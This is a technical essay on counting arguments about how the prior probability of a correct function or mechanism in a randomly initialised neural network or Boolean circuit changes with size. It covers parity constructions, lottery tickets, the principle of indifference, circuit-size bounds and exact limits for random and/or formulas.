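# Network size and the prior probability of a correct mechanism: what counting arguments show

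## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. Training changes the weights step by step until the outputs match a set of examples. Engineers normally draw the starting weights at random, which is called random initialisation.

A network with random weights computes something, though rarely anything useful. How likely is it to carry out one particular correct computation, and does that probability rise or fall as the network gets larger? Versions of this question come up in research on why trained networks do well on data they weren't trained on, and in disputes about which goals an advanced AI system will probably end up with. People usually approach it with a counting argument, in which they compare the number of ways a network can be right with the number of ways it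 can be wrong.

### Parity in a small network and a larger one

The parity function of three input bits, each 0 or 1, indicates whether the number of ones is odd. For two bits, it is the same as "exclusive or" (XOR).

A small network for the task might have three inputs, one hidden layer of four units and one output unit. Each hidden unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a further number called its bias, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs the sum unchanged if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output unit does the same with the outputs of the four hidden units. Counting biases as weights, as is usual, this network has 21 weights, and one with forty hidden units has 201. A weight setting assigns a value to every weight in the network.

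*A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) gives two ReLU networks that compute the parity of three bits, one with four hidden units and one with six, and a general construction that uses 2^k hidden units for k bits.

*Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) describes one way of doing this, which amounts to counting. One hidden threshold unit outputs 1 if there is at least one 1 among the inputs, a second if there are at least two, and a third if there are three. The output unit takes the first, subtracts the second and adds the third. With two ones in the input this comes to 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and with three it comes to 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Every hidden unit has input weights of 1, and their biases are −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The output unit has weights 1, −1 and 1 and a bias of −0.5.

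That leaves one spare hidden unit in the small network. It cannot change the result as long as its weight into the output stays below 0.5 in size. The larger network has 37 spare units, and their combined effect must not change the result either. If the networks' numbers are drawn at random, 21 for the small one and 201 for the large one, which network is more likely to contain the counting method and have it determine the output?

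"Correct" means matching a chosen target on all eight possible inputs, whether or not they occur in any training data. "A priori" means before any data have influenced the weights. An a priori probability depends on the prior measure, which is the probability distribution from which the weights are drawn. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, found that the same function can have different probabilities under Gaussian and uniform weights.

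"Specific" can describe a function or a mechanism. The function is the network's input-output behaviour, regardless of how the network computes it. The mechanism is the internal computation that produces that behaviour. Counting is one mechanism for parity. Another is a tree of XOR gates, which combines the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on; *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?* (2018) sets weights by hand to build such a tree. A third is a lookup table with one hidden unit for every possible input pattern. These mechanisms differ a lot in size. According to the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), the XOR tree needs 3(N − 1) units for N bits, when N is a power of two, and the table needs 2^N hidden units. For sixteen bits, that is 45 units for the tree and 65,536 for the table.

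A specified mechanism can never be more probable than the function it produces, since every network with the mechanism also computes the function. The difference matters in practice because, as Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue in *You Are What You Eat*, two networks can do equally well on the training data but compute their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on new inputs.

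### Reading a network as a circuit

Parity is a Boolean function, which takes bits and returns a bit. With n input bits there are 2^n possible inputs and 2^(2^n) possible functions, so there are 256 functions of three bits and 65,536 of four. A logic gate is a small Boolean function used as a building block, such as NOT, AND, OR or XOR. A circuit is a set of gates with the outputs of some wired to the inputs of others, without loops. A circuit family contains all the circuits that a given building rule allows, with a size that can be increased. The complexity of a function is the size of the smallest circuit in the family that computes it.

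Logic gates can be built from network units. A threshold unit with two input weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5 outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. With a bias of −0.5 it is an OR gate. No single threshold unit can compute XOR, but two ReLUs can, because ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1) equals 0, 1 and 0 when a + b is 0, 1 and 2. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) gives modules of this kind for NOT, AND, OR and XOR. Replacing each gate of a circuit with its module yields a network that agrees with the circuit on every Boolean input. Each module has a logical meaning, but a single unit inside it need not have one.

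Going from a finished network back to a circuit requires more definitions. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, use "circuit" for a part of the network itself, made up of some of its units and connections, with at least one path from inputs to outputs. A mapping then specifies which activations of those units count as 0 and which as 1. The mapping must be consistent, meaning that computing a step in the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then computing the step with gates. Under such a definition, a network can implement the counting method without containing the exact numbers listed above.

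A gate still works when its weights change slightly. Input weights of 1.1 and 0.9 with a bias of −1.4 also make an AND gate. Each gate therefore occupies a region in the space of weight settings, and the region's share of the total volume is the probability of getting that gate from uniformly random weights. For a single threshold unit, these volumes can be worked out by hand. In a discussion under the essay *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, the commenter drocta let two weights and a bias vary uniformly over the same interval around zero. Drocta found that AND takes up 1/48 of the space, OR 2/48, the function that always outputs 1 takes up 13/48, and XOR takes up none.

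### Three quantities that can move apart

The prior fraction is the probability that weights drawn at random from the prior implement the specified function or mechanism. For AND in drocta's example, it is 1/48. Mingard and colleagues write it as P(f) when the target is a function f. If each of N weights can take only two values and all 2^N combinations are equally probable, the prior fraction is the number of correct combinations divided by 2^N.

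Containment is the presence of a correct circuit somewhere in the network, whether or not the output depends on it. The quantity of interest is the probability that a random network has such a circuit. The basic formula comes from *Plant 'n' Seek* (2021). Suppose a target unit has k parameters and each random parameter falls within the required tolerance of its target with probability ε. Then the probability that none of n random units matches the target is (1 − ε^k)^n, which shrinks as n grows.

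The conditional fraction is the share of correct settings among those that fit the training data. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study a procedure called guess and check in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, which draws weight settings at random from the prior until one fits the data, and keeps that one. If the data cover five of the eight inputs of three-bit parity, the other three outputs are free, so eight different functions fit, only one of which is parity. The conditional fraction is the probability that the setting guess and check keeps computes parity. If the data contain no errors, every correct setting fits, and the conditional fraction equals the prior fraction divided by the share of all settings that fit, so it is never smaller than the prior fraction and can be far larger. The prior fraction determines how many guesses a blind search takes.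 Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that a target with prior probability p takes 1/p guesses on average, which for the AND gate means 48.

A toy case shows that containment can rise with network size while the prior fraction falls. The target is AND, and the hidden units are random threshold units like drocta's. Each hidden unit is connected to the output with probability one half. The network counts as correct only if exactly one unit is connected and that unit is an AND gate. Going from four hidden units to forty raises containment, the probability that at least one unit is an AND gate, from 1 − (47/48)^4, about 8%, to about 57%. The prior fraction, the probability that the network is correct, falls from 4 × 1/48 × 1/16, about 0.5%, to less than one in a trillion.

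The strict wiring rule causes that collapse. If the output copied the first hidden unit, the prior fraction would be 1/48 at both sizes, and containment would rise as before.

The conditional fraction can rise while the prior fraction falls, because the conditional fraction is the prior fraction divided by the share of settings that fit the data. Suppose that enlarging a network cuts the share of correct settings from one in a thousand to one in a million, and the share that fits the data from one in ten to one in a hundred thousand. The conditional fraction then rises from 1% to 10%. These numbers are invented, but the definitions allow them.

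### More ways to be wrong, more room to be right

The pessimistic intuition is based on the size of the space. If every weight can take two values, the network with 21 weights has about two million settings and the one with 201 has about 3 × 10^60. There is still only one intended mechanism, so it seems that the alternatives must far outnumber it. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general pattern: if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. This doesn't establish how many of the added settings are also correct, and any formal version has to count those.

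The optimistic intuition is that a larger network has more room for a correct mechanism. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), Frankle and Carbin proposed that large random networks contain sparse subnetworks that can match the whole network's performance when trained on their own. They also found that larger networks, which contain more subnetworks, yield more accurate "winning tickets" at any given number of remaining weights. A stronger version of the hypothesis is that a large enough random network contains subnetworks that approximate a target without any training. *Double-Scoring* (2026) treats it as settled that these strong tickets exist and works on how to find them. For parity, *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) reports that wider networks are more likely to contain "lucky" units, whose random starting weights happen to suit the task.

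The argument relies on the number of candidate subnetworks, which grows exponentially with model size, a point made in a comment quoted in *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) compare this reasoning to buying more lottery tickets. They also call it misleading because it treats a subnetwork as if the rest of the network were not there.

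Both intuitions could be correct, because the pessimistic one is about the prior fraction and the optimistic one is about containment. They conflict only if someone confuses the two quantities.

### What it means to enlarge a network

Going from four hidden units to forty increases the width, the number of units in a layer. Adding layers increases the depth. The two changes can have opposite effects even in simple models. Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, which represents the layers of a network as a product of several matrices. They proved that networks found by guess and check generalise worse as width grows and better as depth grows, though the conditions for the two results differ somewhat. Increasing either width or depth can also let a network express a function it couldn't express before. For example, the prior fraction of XOR is zero without a hidden layer. Mingard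 and colleagues showed that one hidden layer of n + 2^(n−1) + 1 units is enough to express every Boolean function of n bits, which comes to 8 units for three bits and 523 for ten.

Adding inputs also makes a network larger, but it changes the problem too. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trains networks on parities that depend on only half of the input bits, and training has to find which half. With ten input bits there are 252 possible halves, and with twenty there are 184,756. Paren varies the width separately from the number of bits to distinguish the effect of a wider network from that of a harder problem.

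Finally, "larger" may refer to the task. A harder task may require a larger minimum circuit, whatever the size of the network around it. Outside the laboratory, this tends to accompany the other kinds of growth, since people usually give larger models harder work. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* therefore asks how fast the smallest useful subnetwork grows as tasks get harder. In Frankle and Carbin's experiments, that subnetwork was 3.6% of the full network's size. If that share stayed constant as models and tasks grew together, the required circuit would grow in proportion to the model, unlike a fixed parity circuit in an ever wider network.

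## The basic counting argument and four ways it can come out

Written out in full, the pessimistic intuition is an argument with three premises.

1. The number of possible weight settings grows exponentially with the size of the network.
2. The number of correct settings grows more slowly.
3. All settings are equally probable.

The prior fraction of correct settings therefore falls as the network grows. For example, if each added part doubles the number of all settings but multiplies the number of correct ones by only 1.9, the fraction falls by 5% with each part. After a hundred parts, it is 0.6% of its starting value.

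Arguments of this form are older than neural networks. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds the same steps in creationist writing about proteins, which counts the possible sequences, estimates that a tiny share of them work, and concludes that chance could never have found one. Gyges objects that evolution doesn't pick whole proteins at random, and that training doesn't pick whole networks at random either. This objection is about what training can reach. Gyges agrees with the pessimists on the a priori question, calling the odds that a very large untrained network does anything useful "astronomically poor". But we can't tell from poor odds at one size whether the odds get worse at a larger size.

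The claim about exponential growth is correct, since each added two-valued weight doubles the number of settings. The number of circuits grows even faster, because each new gate also gives the other gates one more place to connect. Over three inputs, there are 36 formulas with one AND, OR, NAND (NOT AND) or NOR (NOT OR) gate, and about 7.5 × 10^31 with twenty such gates. For continuous weights, volumes replace counts. The argument can fail at either of its other two premises.

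### What the added parts do

How fast the number of correct settings grows with network size depends on how the rest of the network affects the mechanism. We can illustrate this with a toy model in which the network is a string of N random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the mechanism requires particular values in c = 20 of them.

Suppose first that the other bits are inert, like comments in a computer program. They can take any values, so 2^(N−c) of the 2^N strings are correct, and the fraction is 2^−c. That is about 9.5 × 10^−7, or roughly one in a million, whether the string has twenty bits or twenty billion. Each added bit doubles the number of both correct and wrong strings, so the mechanism doesn't become rarer as the space grows.

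Something similar happens in formulas, which have no region set aside for spare parts that don't affect the output. Langdon and Poli (1998), in *Boolean Functions Fitness Spaces*, studied random formulas made from the four gate types above. For three inputs, they evaluated every formula of up to 13 symbols, then sampled ten million formulas at each of several greater lengths. Each function had a minimum length below which no formula computed it. Above that length, its share of formulas rose quickly to a level that hardly changed as the formulas grew. Easy functions began with a high share, which fell to a stable level. The number of correct formulas was therefore growing exponentially, at about the same rate as the total number of formulas. For the parity of six inputs, ten million samples per length included no correct formula, so sampling couldn't show how that function's share changed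 with length.

Spare parts can also disrupt the mechanism. Suppose that each added part is a unit with several random bits, and that it leaves the mechanism's output intact with probability q, independently of the others. After m additions, the fraction of correct settings is 2^−c × q^m. If q is 0.99, a thousand additions multiply the fraction by 4.3 × 10^−5, which reduces it from one in a million to about 4 × 10^−11. The pessimistic argument holds in this case. Although the number of correct settings still grows exponentially, a 1% chance of disruption per part is enough to make them a vanishingly small fraction of the total.

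The result depends on q staying the same as the network grows. The fraction keeps 37% of its original value if a thousand parts each carry a 0.1% risk of damage, and also if a million parts each carry a one-in-a-million risk. So when the risk per part shrinks in proportion to the number of parts, the fraction levels off instead of approaching zero. The result also assumes independence, but the effects of two spare units on the output can cancel. Size alone doesn't determine q or show that it is constant, so both have to be established from the architecture.

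A larger string also has more places where the mechanism could occur. Suppose the N bits are divided into N/c blocks of c bits, and the mechanism counts as present if any block has the right values. The probability of this outcome, called containment, is 1 − (1 − 2^−c)^(N/c). With c = 20, it is 9.5 × 10^−7 for one block, 9.5 × 10^−4 for a thousand blocks, and 0.61 for a million blocks.

The output still has to come from the right block. Suppose more random bits act as a pointer, and the output is whatever the block at that address computes. That block is correct with probability 2^−20, however many blocks there are. A million blocks give a million chances to include the mechanism, but they also give the pointer a million places to point to, and the two effects cancel exactly.

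The remaining possibility is that c grows with N. If the mechanism always takes up 2% of the string, it needs 20 bits when N is 1,000 and 40 bits when N is 2,000. Doubling the string squares the fraction, from about 10^−6 to about 10^−12. The number of blocks stays at fifty, so the probability of containment falls from about 5 × 10^−5 to 5 × 10^−11. For containment to be likely, the string needs around 2^c blocks, which is about a million for 20 bits and a billion for 30. Containment therefore stays likely as N grows only if c grows very slowly, roughly as the logarithm of N.

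### A case with random wiring

A mechanism can require more bits just because the network around it is bigger. In a circuit with random wiring, each of the mechanism's wires has to come from one particular gate. Singling out one gate in a layer of w gates takes log2(w) bits, so each wire takes more bits in a wider layer. But a wider layer also has more gates that could play each role in the mechanism, so the net effect depends on the mechanism's shape.

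The basic counting argument uses a layered circuit with w gates in every layer. Each gate gets its two inputs from random gates in the layer below, and one particular gate in the top layer gives the output. The pattern we are looking for lies beneath that output gate and consists of v further gates and e wires between gates.

- There are about w possible positions for each of the v gates, so about w^v ways to place the pattern.
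- Each wire comes from the required gate with a probability proportional to 1/w, so a given placement has all its wires with a probability proportional to w^−e.
- The expected number of complete patterns is the product of the two, and is proportional to w^(v−e). The gate types and the connections to the circuit's inputs add further factors, but these don't depend on w.

In a tree-shaped mechanism, every gate below the output feeds exactly one other gate. There are as many wires as free gates, so v equals e and the expected count stays constant as the circuit gets wider. If one intermediate result feeds two gates, there is one more wire but no additional gate, and the expected count is proportional to 1/w. Each further reuse divides the expected count by w again.

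An exact calculation for a small example agrees with this. Let the output gate read gates A and B, and let A and B each read two different gates in the layer below. The probability that A and B share at least one input is 1 − (w − 2)(w − 3)/(w(w − 1)), which is 38% at width 10, 4.0% at width 100 and 0.40% at width 1,000, very close to 4/w. In the remaining 62%, 96% and 99.6% of cases, they share no inputs and the circuit is a tree.

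Physicists and biologists use the same calculation to study networks in general. In *Subgraphs in random networks*, Itzkovitz, Milo and colleagues show that if the average number of connections per node stays fixed, the expected number of copies of a pattern with n nodes and g connections in a random network of N nodes is proportional to N^(n−g). This count has one more power of N than the count for the circuit with a fixed output gate, because here no node has a fixed position. As N grows, the expected number of trees grows in proportion to N, the number of patterns with a single loop stays constant, and the number of denser patterns falls toward zero.

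The expected number of correct blocks can differ from the probability that a network contains at least one. For example, with a million blocks of 20 bits, the expected number is 0.95, while the probability of at least one is 0.61. But if the expected number goes to zero, almost no random network contains the pattern, as *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* points out.

So far, this seems to favour the pessimists for any mechanism that reuses intermediate results, as efficient circuits constantly do. One can build XOR from three gates, as the AND of an OR and a NAND. In the 45-gate XOR tree for the parity of sixteen bits, fourteen intermediate results each feed two gates. At a width of 1,000, those fourteen reuses lower the mechanism's prior probability by a factor of 10^42.

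The calculation above is for the mechanism. The function can also be produced another way, because two separate gates can compute the same intermediate result. Let p be the probability that a random gate in the relevant layer computes that result, and treat separate gates as independent. The two wires lead to the same gate with probability 1/w, and that gate computes the result with probability p. Otherwise they lead to two different gates, which both compute it with probability p². The total probability is p/w + p²(1 − 1/w). If p is one in a thousand, this is about 1.0 × 10^−4 at width 10, 2.0 × 10^−6 at width 1,000 and 1.0 × 10^−6 at width 100,000. As the circuit widens from 10, the probability falls about a hundredfold and levels off near p².

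The limit agrees with a result in *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines* (Mozeika, Li and Saad, 2020), which derives the distribution of functions in random layered circuits as the width goes to infinity. To find the probability that a gate computes a function f, one treats its inputs as independent draws from the distribution in the layer below and applies the gate to them. This is the same calculation as for a tree, and the probability depends on the depth, the type of gate and the circuit's inputs, but not on the width.

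At realistic widths, duplicating gates can lower the probability of a correct circuit more than reusing them does. Without any reuse, the XOR construction for sixteen bits needs 255 gates instead of 45. Even if each of the 210 additional gates had a one-half chance of being correct, together they would lower the probability by a factor of about 10^63, far more than the fourteen reuses do at width 1,000. The 1/w penalty therefore still matters until the circuit is very wide.

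These results depend on the wiring rule. *Subgraphs in random networks* also covers networks with hubs, a few nodes that have very many connections. In those networks, three-node loops in which one node feeds another both directly and through a third can become more numerous as the network grows, whereas in an ordinary random network their number stays constant. In networks where nodes connect only to near neighbours, every pattern's count grows in proportion to N, according to *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*. Reusing a result then reduces the count by a factor that depends on the size of the neighbourhood but not on the size of the whole network. In a fully connected neural network, every unit takes input from every unit in the layer below, so no wires are drawn at random. Instead, the weights on unwanted connections have to be small enough, or cancel well enough, not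 to disturb the result. The derivation shows how a mechanism's shape can set its rate of decline, but the exponents don't apply to ordinary neural networks.

### Equally probable in what sense?

Even with a reliable count of correct settings, dividing it by the total gives a probability only if all the settings are equally probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) quotes Pierre-Simon Laplace, who defined probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that we are equally uncertain about each. John Maynard Keynes later gave the name "principle of indifference" to the rule that we should give alternatives equal probability if we know no reason to expect one rather than another. The encyclopedia raises the worry that Laplace's definition is circular, since it is hard to explain equal uncertainty without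 already using equal probabilities.

A bigger difficulty is that the answer depends on how we describe the alternatives. The mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the standard example in 1888. He asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it.

- Choose the two endpoints at random on the circumference. With one endpoint at a corner of the triangle, the chord is longer if the other lies on the third of the circumference opposite. The probability is 1/3.
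- Choose a direction, and then a random distance from the centre. The chord is longer if that distance is less than half the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint lies in a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method treats all of its own alternatives equally. A similar puzzle arises with only one unknown number. Suppose a mixture contains between a third as much wine as water and three times as much. The probability that it contains at most twice as much wine as water is 5/8 if every ratio of wine to water is equally probable, but 15/16 if every ratio of water to wine is equally probable, even though the mixture and what we know about it are the same in both cases.

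In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel examines and rejects two attempts to rescue the principle. One treats Bertrand's question as several questions, each with its own answer. The other, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, uses symmetry to single out one answer. Shackel argues that Jaynes solved a restricted version of the problem instead of the original. In Shackel's analysis, applying indifference to a continuous set requires a measure, a rule for how large each part of the set is, because the principle can turn those sizes into probabilities but can't provide them.

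The same thing happens with networks, even very small ones. Three ways of applying a uniform distribution give three different sets of probabilities for the functions of two bits. The first treats all 16 functions as equally probable. The second treats all 16 single-gate formulas as equally probable, where the gate is one of the four types above and each of its inputs can be either bit. The third draws the weights and bias of a single threshold unit uniformly at random, as in the previous section's example.

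| Function | All functions equal | All one-gate formulas equal | Uniform weights in one threshold unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/16 | 1/8 | 1/48 |
| Always 1 | 1/16 | 0 | 13/48 |
| XOR | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |

Larger circuits don't remove the disagreement. Mozeika, Li and Saad studied infinitely wide circuits. When these circuits are also very deep, they compute every Boolean function with equal probability if they are built from majority gates and can read the inputs, their negations and both constants, but they all compute the same function if they are built from AND gates. Langdon and Poli found that adding XOR to their four gate types made the parity functions much more common. In each of these families the wiring is random and no circuit is favoured over another, so the choice of gates alone determines which functions are common.

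If all functions of n bits are equally probable, each has probability 1/2^(2^n), and enlarging the network doesn't change this once it can express them all. The pessimistic argument relies on the number of equally probable options growing with the network, so those options must be settings or circuits rather than functions.

The assumption that all settings are equally probable is also ambiguous. Computers commonly store a weight as 32 bits, eight of which give the number's scale. If all bit patterns are equally probable, the weight's absolute value is between 1 and 2 with probability 1/256. If the weight is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, that probability is 1/2. Both are reasonable readings of "every value is equally likely".

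Random initialisation avoids the problem of defending a measure, because someone has already chosen a distribution. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, notes that dice and coins have definite probabilities because of their physical set-up, such as a perfectly regular cube rolled hard enough. Shackel mentions an equivalent for chords, in which birds fly over a circular flower bed and their entry and exit points define the lines. Shackel considers such cases beside the point because they replace the principle of indifference with facts about a particular process. For a network, those facts are what the counting argument needs. The initialisation code determines how the weights are drawn, so the prior fraction under that code has a definite value. When there is no such procedure, as in some arguments about the goals of future AI systems, anyone making a counting argument has to defend a measure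 first.

### Most functions need a large circuit

All the cases so far assumed that the network is big enough to contain the mechanism. Below that size the prior fraction is zero, so enlarging the network cannot lower it. Claude Shannon's *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949) showed that nearly every Boolean function is too complex for circuits of moderate size to compute. The proof is also a counting argument. If there are far fewer small circuits than the 2^(2^n) functions of n bits, most functions have no small circuit.

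*Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions* (Frandsen and Miltersen, 2005) gives a short version of the counting argument. It turns a circuit with n inputs and s two-input gates into a list of instructions for a simple machine that keeps a stack of bits. A push instruction puts a bit on top of the stack, either an input or an earlier result. A gate instruction takes the top two bits, applies a gate and puts the result back. The circuit needs s gate instructions and s + 1 push instructions, and the whole list takes at most (s + 1)(7 + log2(n + s)) bits. A list of B bits can distinguish at most 2^B functions, and there are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n inputs, so if B is less than 2^n, some functions are left out.

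With ten inputs, there are 2^1024 possible functions. For 74 gates, the formula gives just over 1,004 bits, so circuits of that size compute at most about 2^1004 of these functions, or fewer than one in 700,000. With 50 gates, the share is below 10^−109. Lecture notes from the University of Washington show that, for larger n, at most one function in 2^(2^(n−2)) has a circuit with 2^n/(4n) gates. For twenty inputs, at most one function in 2^262,144 has a circuit with about 13,000 gates.

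The boundary is sharp. Beame (2008) states Shannon's theorem as showing that any share of the functions short of all of them need about 2^n/n gates, minus a term that becomes relatively unimportant as n grows. Oleg Lupanov proved in 1958 that about 2^n/n gates are also enough for every function. Jukna (2012), in *Boolean Function Complexity*, reproduces his construction, which saves gates by computing many small pieces of the function once and sharing them. So nearly all functions have a prior fraction of zero in a family of circuits with slightly fewer than 2^n/n gates, and none do once the family allows slightly more. Jukna also proves that, over most of the range below this boundary, allowing four times as many gates always makes at least one new function computable.

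A circuit needs far fewer gates if it has to be correct on only a limited set of inputs. For D chosen inputs, Jukna gives a bound of about D/log2(D) gates, plus a term proportional to the number of input bits, n. With a thousand examples and twenty input bits, the main term is about 100 gates, compared with about 52,000 for a typical complete function. A network can therefore be large enough to fit its training data but far too small to compute most of the functions that fit that data.

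The functions people care about are usually not typical. Parity, for example, can be computed by a small tree of XOR gates, so it has a positive prior fraction even at a modest circuit size. Counting shows that most functions need large circuits, but it doesn't identify one that does. Jukna observed in 2012 that researchers still couldn't prove, for any explicit function, that the required number of AND, OR and NOT gates grows faster than linearly with n. The smallest circuit size that gives a particular target a positive prior fraction may therefore be unknown.

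Every weight setting computes exactly one function, so at every network size the prior fractions of all the functions add up to 1 and their average is 1/2^(2^n). If enlarging the network makes one function rarer, it must make others more common by the same total amount, and a correct function could be in either group. The number of distinct mechanisms, however, keeps growing with the network. If each network counts as having a single overall mechanism, the average prior fraction of a mechanism must therefore fall, even where the fraction of the function it computes stays the same.

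## Exact results for random Boolean formulas

For Boolean formulas, mathematicians have worked out what happens to each function, not just what happens on average. A formula is a circuit in which every gate passes its output to only one other gate, so it forms a tree with the output at the root.

### And/or trees

In an and/or tree, every branching point is an AND or OR gate with two inputs, and every leaf is a literal, meaning one of k input variables or its negation. A tree with m gates has m + 1 leaves. Each gate can be one of two types, each leaf can be one of 2k literals, and the number of tree shapes is the Catalan number C_m (1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 for zero to four gates). So there are 2^m × (2k)^(m+1) × C_m trees with m gates. Under the uniform distribution over these trees, the probability of a function is the share of them that compute it.

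Lefmann and Savický proved in 1997 that, for any fixed number of variables, this share converges to a limit as the trees grow, and that the limit is above zero for every function. Gardy and Woods (2005), in *And/or tree probabilities of Boolean functions*, credit them with the first explicit proof. Once the trees are large, each added gate multiplies both the total number of trees and the number of correct trees by about 16k. The second premise of the pessimistic argument, that the number of correct settings grows more slowly than the number of all settings, is therefore false for these trees. Langdon and Poli saw the share level off in samples of similar formulas, and Lefmann and Savický's result proves that it does so for these trees.

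### One variable, worked through

With a single variable x there are only four functions: x, NOT x, True (always 1) and False (always 0). Chauvin, Flajolet and colleagues (2003), in *And/Or trees revisited*, give equations from which one can count the trees for each. A tree with at least one gate computes x in six cases:

- both branches compute x, and the top gate is AND or OR (two cases);
- the top gate is AND, one branch computes x and the other computes True (two cases, left and right);
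- the top gate is OR, one branch computes x and the other computes False (two cases).

A similar list covers True. The counts for small trees therefore determine the counts for larger ones.

| Gates | Trees | P(x) | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 64 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 640 | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| 4 | 7,168 | 0.232 | 0.268 |
| Limit | | 0.211 | 0.289 |

By symmetry, NOT x has the same probability as x, and False has the same probability as True. The probability of x falls and then flattens out, while the probability of True rises.

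To find the limit, Chauvin and colleagues use generating functions. A generating function is a power series in which the coefficient of z^m is the number of trees with m gates. Multiplying two such series adds up all the ways of dividing the gates between two branches, so each list of cases becomes one short equation. If X, A and T are the series for x, for True and for all trees, then:

- T = 2 + 2zT²
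- X = 1 + 2zX² + 4zXA
- A = 2zX² + 2zAT

The first equation has the solution T = (1 − √(1 − 16z))/(4z). The square root stops being real when z exceeds 1/16, and this singularity makes the coefficients grow by a factor approaching 16 per gate. X and A have the same kind of square-root singularity at the same point. Near z = 1/16, with s = √(1 − 16z), T is about 4 − 4s and X is about 1.464 − 0.845s. The ratio of the counts for large trees approaches the ratio of the coefficients of s, so the limit of P(x) is 0.845/4, or about 0.211. The exact value is (√3 − 1)/(2√3).

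The same method works for any number of variables but needs one equation per function. Two variables require 16 equations and three require 256, which symmetry reduces to 4 and 14. For larger numbers of variables, a general theorem about such systems guarantees that all the series become singular at the same point in the same way, so every function has a positive limit. Finding the limits' values still requires solving the system.

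### What large formulas compute

| Function | Gates in its smallest tree | One variable | Two variables | Three variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.289 | 0.209 | 0.165 |
| x | 0 | 0.211 | 0.067 | 0.031 |
| AND of two inputs | 1 | – | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| XOR of two inputs | 3 | – | 0.0023 | 0.00019 |
| Majority of three | 4 | – | – | 0.00015 |
| Parity of three | 9 | – | – | 0.000000081 |

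These limits from Chauvin and colleagues show a strong simplicity bias, meaning that the prior gives simple functions much more probability than complex ones. With three variables, the functions that need at most one gate have about 76% of the probability. More than half of the 256 functions need at least four gates, and together they have about 1%. Three-bit parity is about 48,000 times less likely than it would be if all functions were equally probable.

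Chauvin and colleagues also studied trees that grow by coin flips, where each new node is a leaf with probability one half and otherwise a gate with two new branches. Half of these trees are a single literal. Gardy and Woods describe the limit for large trees as roughly this coin-flip distribution restricted to large trees, so comparing the two isolates the effect of formula size. With three variables, going from the coin-flip trees to very large ones lowers the probability of x from 0.099 to 0.031 and raises that of True from 0.064 to 0.165. The probability of three-bit parity barely changes, from 7.7 × 10^−8 to 8.1 × 10^−8.

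The direction also depends on the number of variables. With three variables, the AND of two inputs has a slightly higher probability among the large trees (0.0100) than under the coin-flip distribution (0.0078). Gardy and Woods proved that the order reverses with enough variables, for AND and for every other function that has a formula using each of its variables only once. For these functions, the ratio of the large-tree probability to the coin-flip probability tends to zero as variables are added.

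### How a large formula can still be right

A tree with a million leaves that computes AND has 999,998 more leaves than it needs. In the toy model with a fixed risk of damage per spare part, that many spare parts would make a correct result extremely unlikely. Gardy and Woods's lower bound shows why and/or trees don't behave this way. Their argument, simplified here and with size measured in leaves, has four steps.

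1. Some trees compute True for an obvious reason, because they contain "x OR NOT x" in a place where the gates above it preserve the 1. There are exactly as many of these trees with m leaves as there are trees of any kind with m − 1 leaves. Each leaf multiplies the number of trees by about 16k, so these obvious cases are already about 1/(16k) of all large trees.
2. Take a smallest tree for the target function f, with L leaves, and join it by an AND gate to a large tree for True. The result still computes f. So does joining it by an OR gate to a large tree for False. With left and right, there are four ways to do this.
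3. If f has M different smallest trees, then at least 4M times as many trees with m leaves compute f as there are trees of any kind with m − L − 1 leaves.
4. Dividing by the number of all trees with m leaves gives P(f) ≥ 4M/(16k)^(L+1) in the limit.

Swapping the two branches at any of the L − 1 gates in a smallest tree gives another smallest tree, so M is at least 2^(L−1) and P(f) is at least 1/(8k)^(L+1). The bound doesn't depend on m, the size of the whole formula. Nearly all the leaves are in a part whose output is constant, and a single "x OR NOT x" near the top of that part can make it constant whatever the other leaves are. The spare parts therefore lower the probability by a single fixed factor, rather than one for each part.

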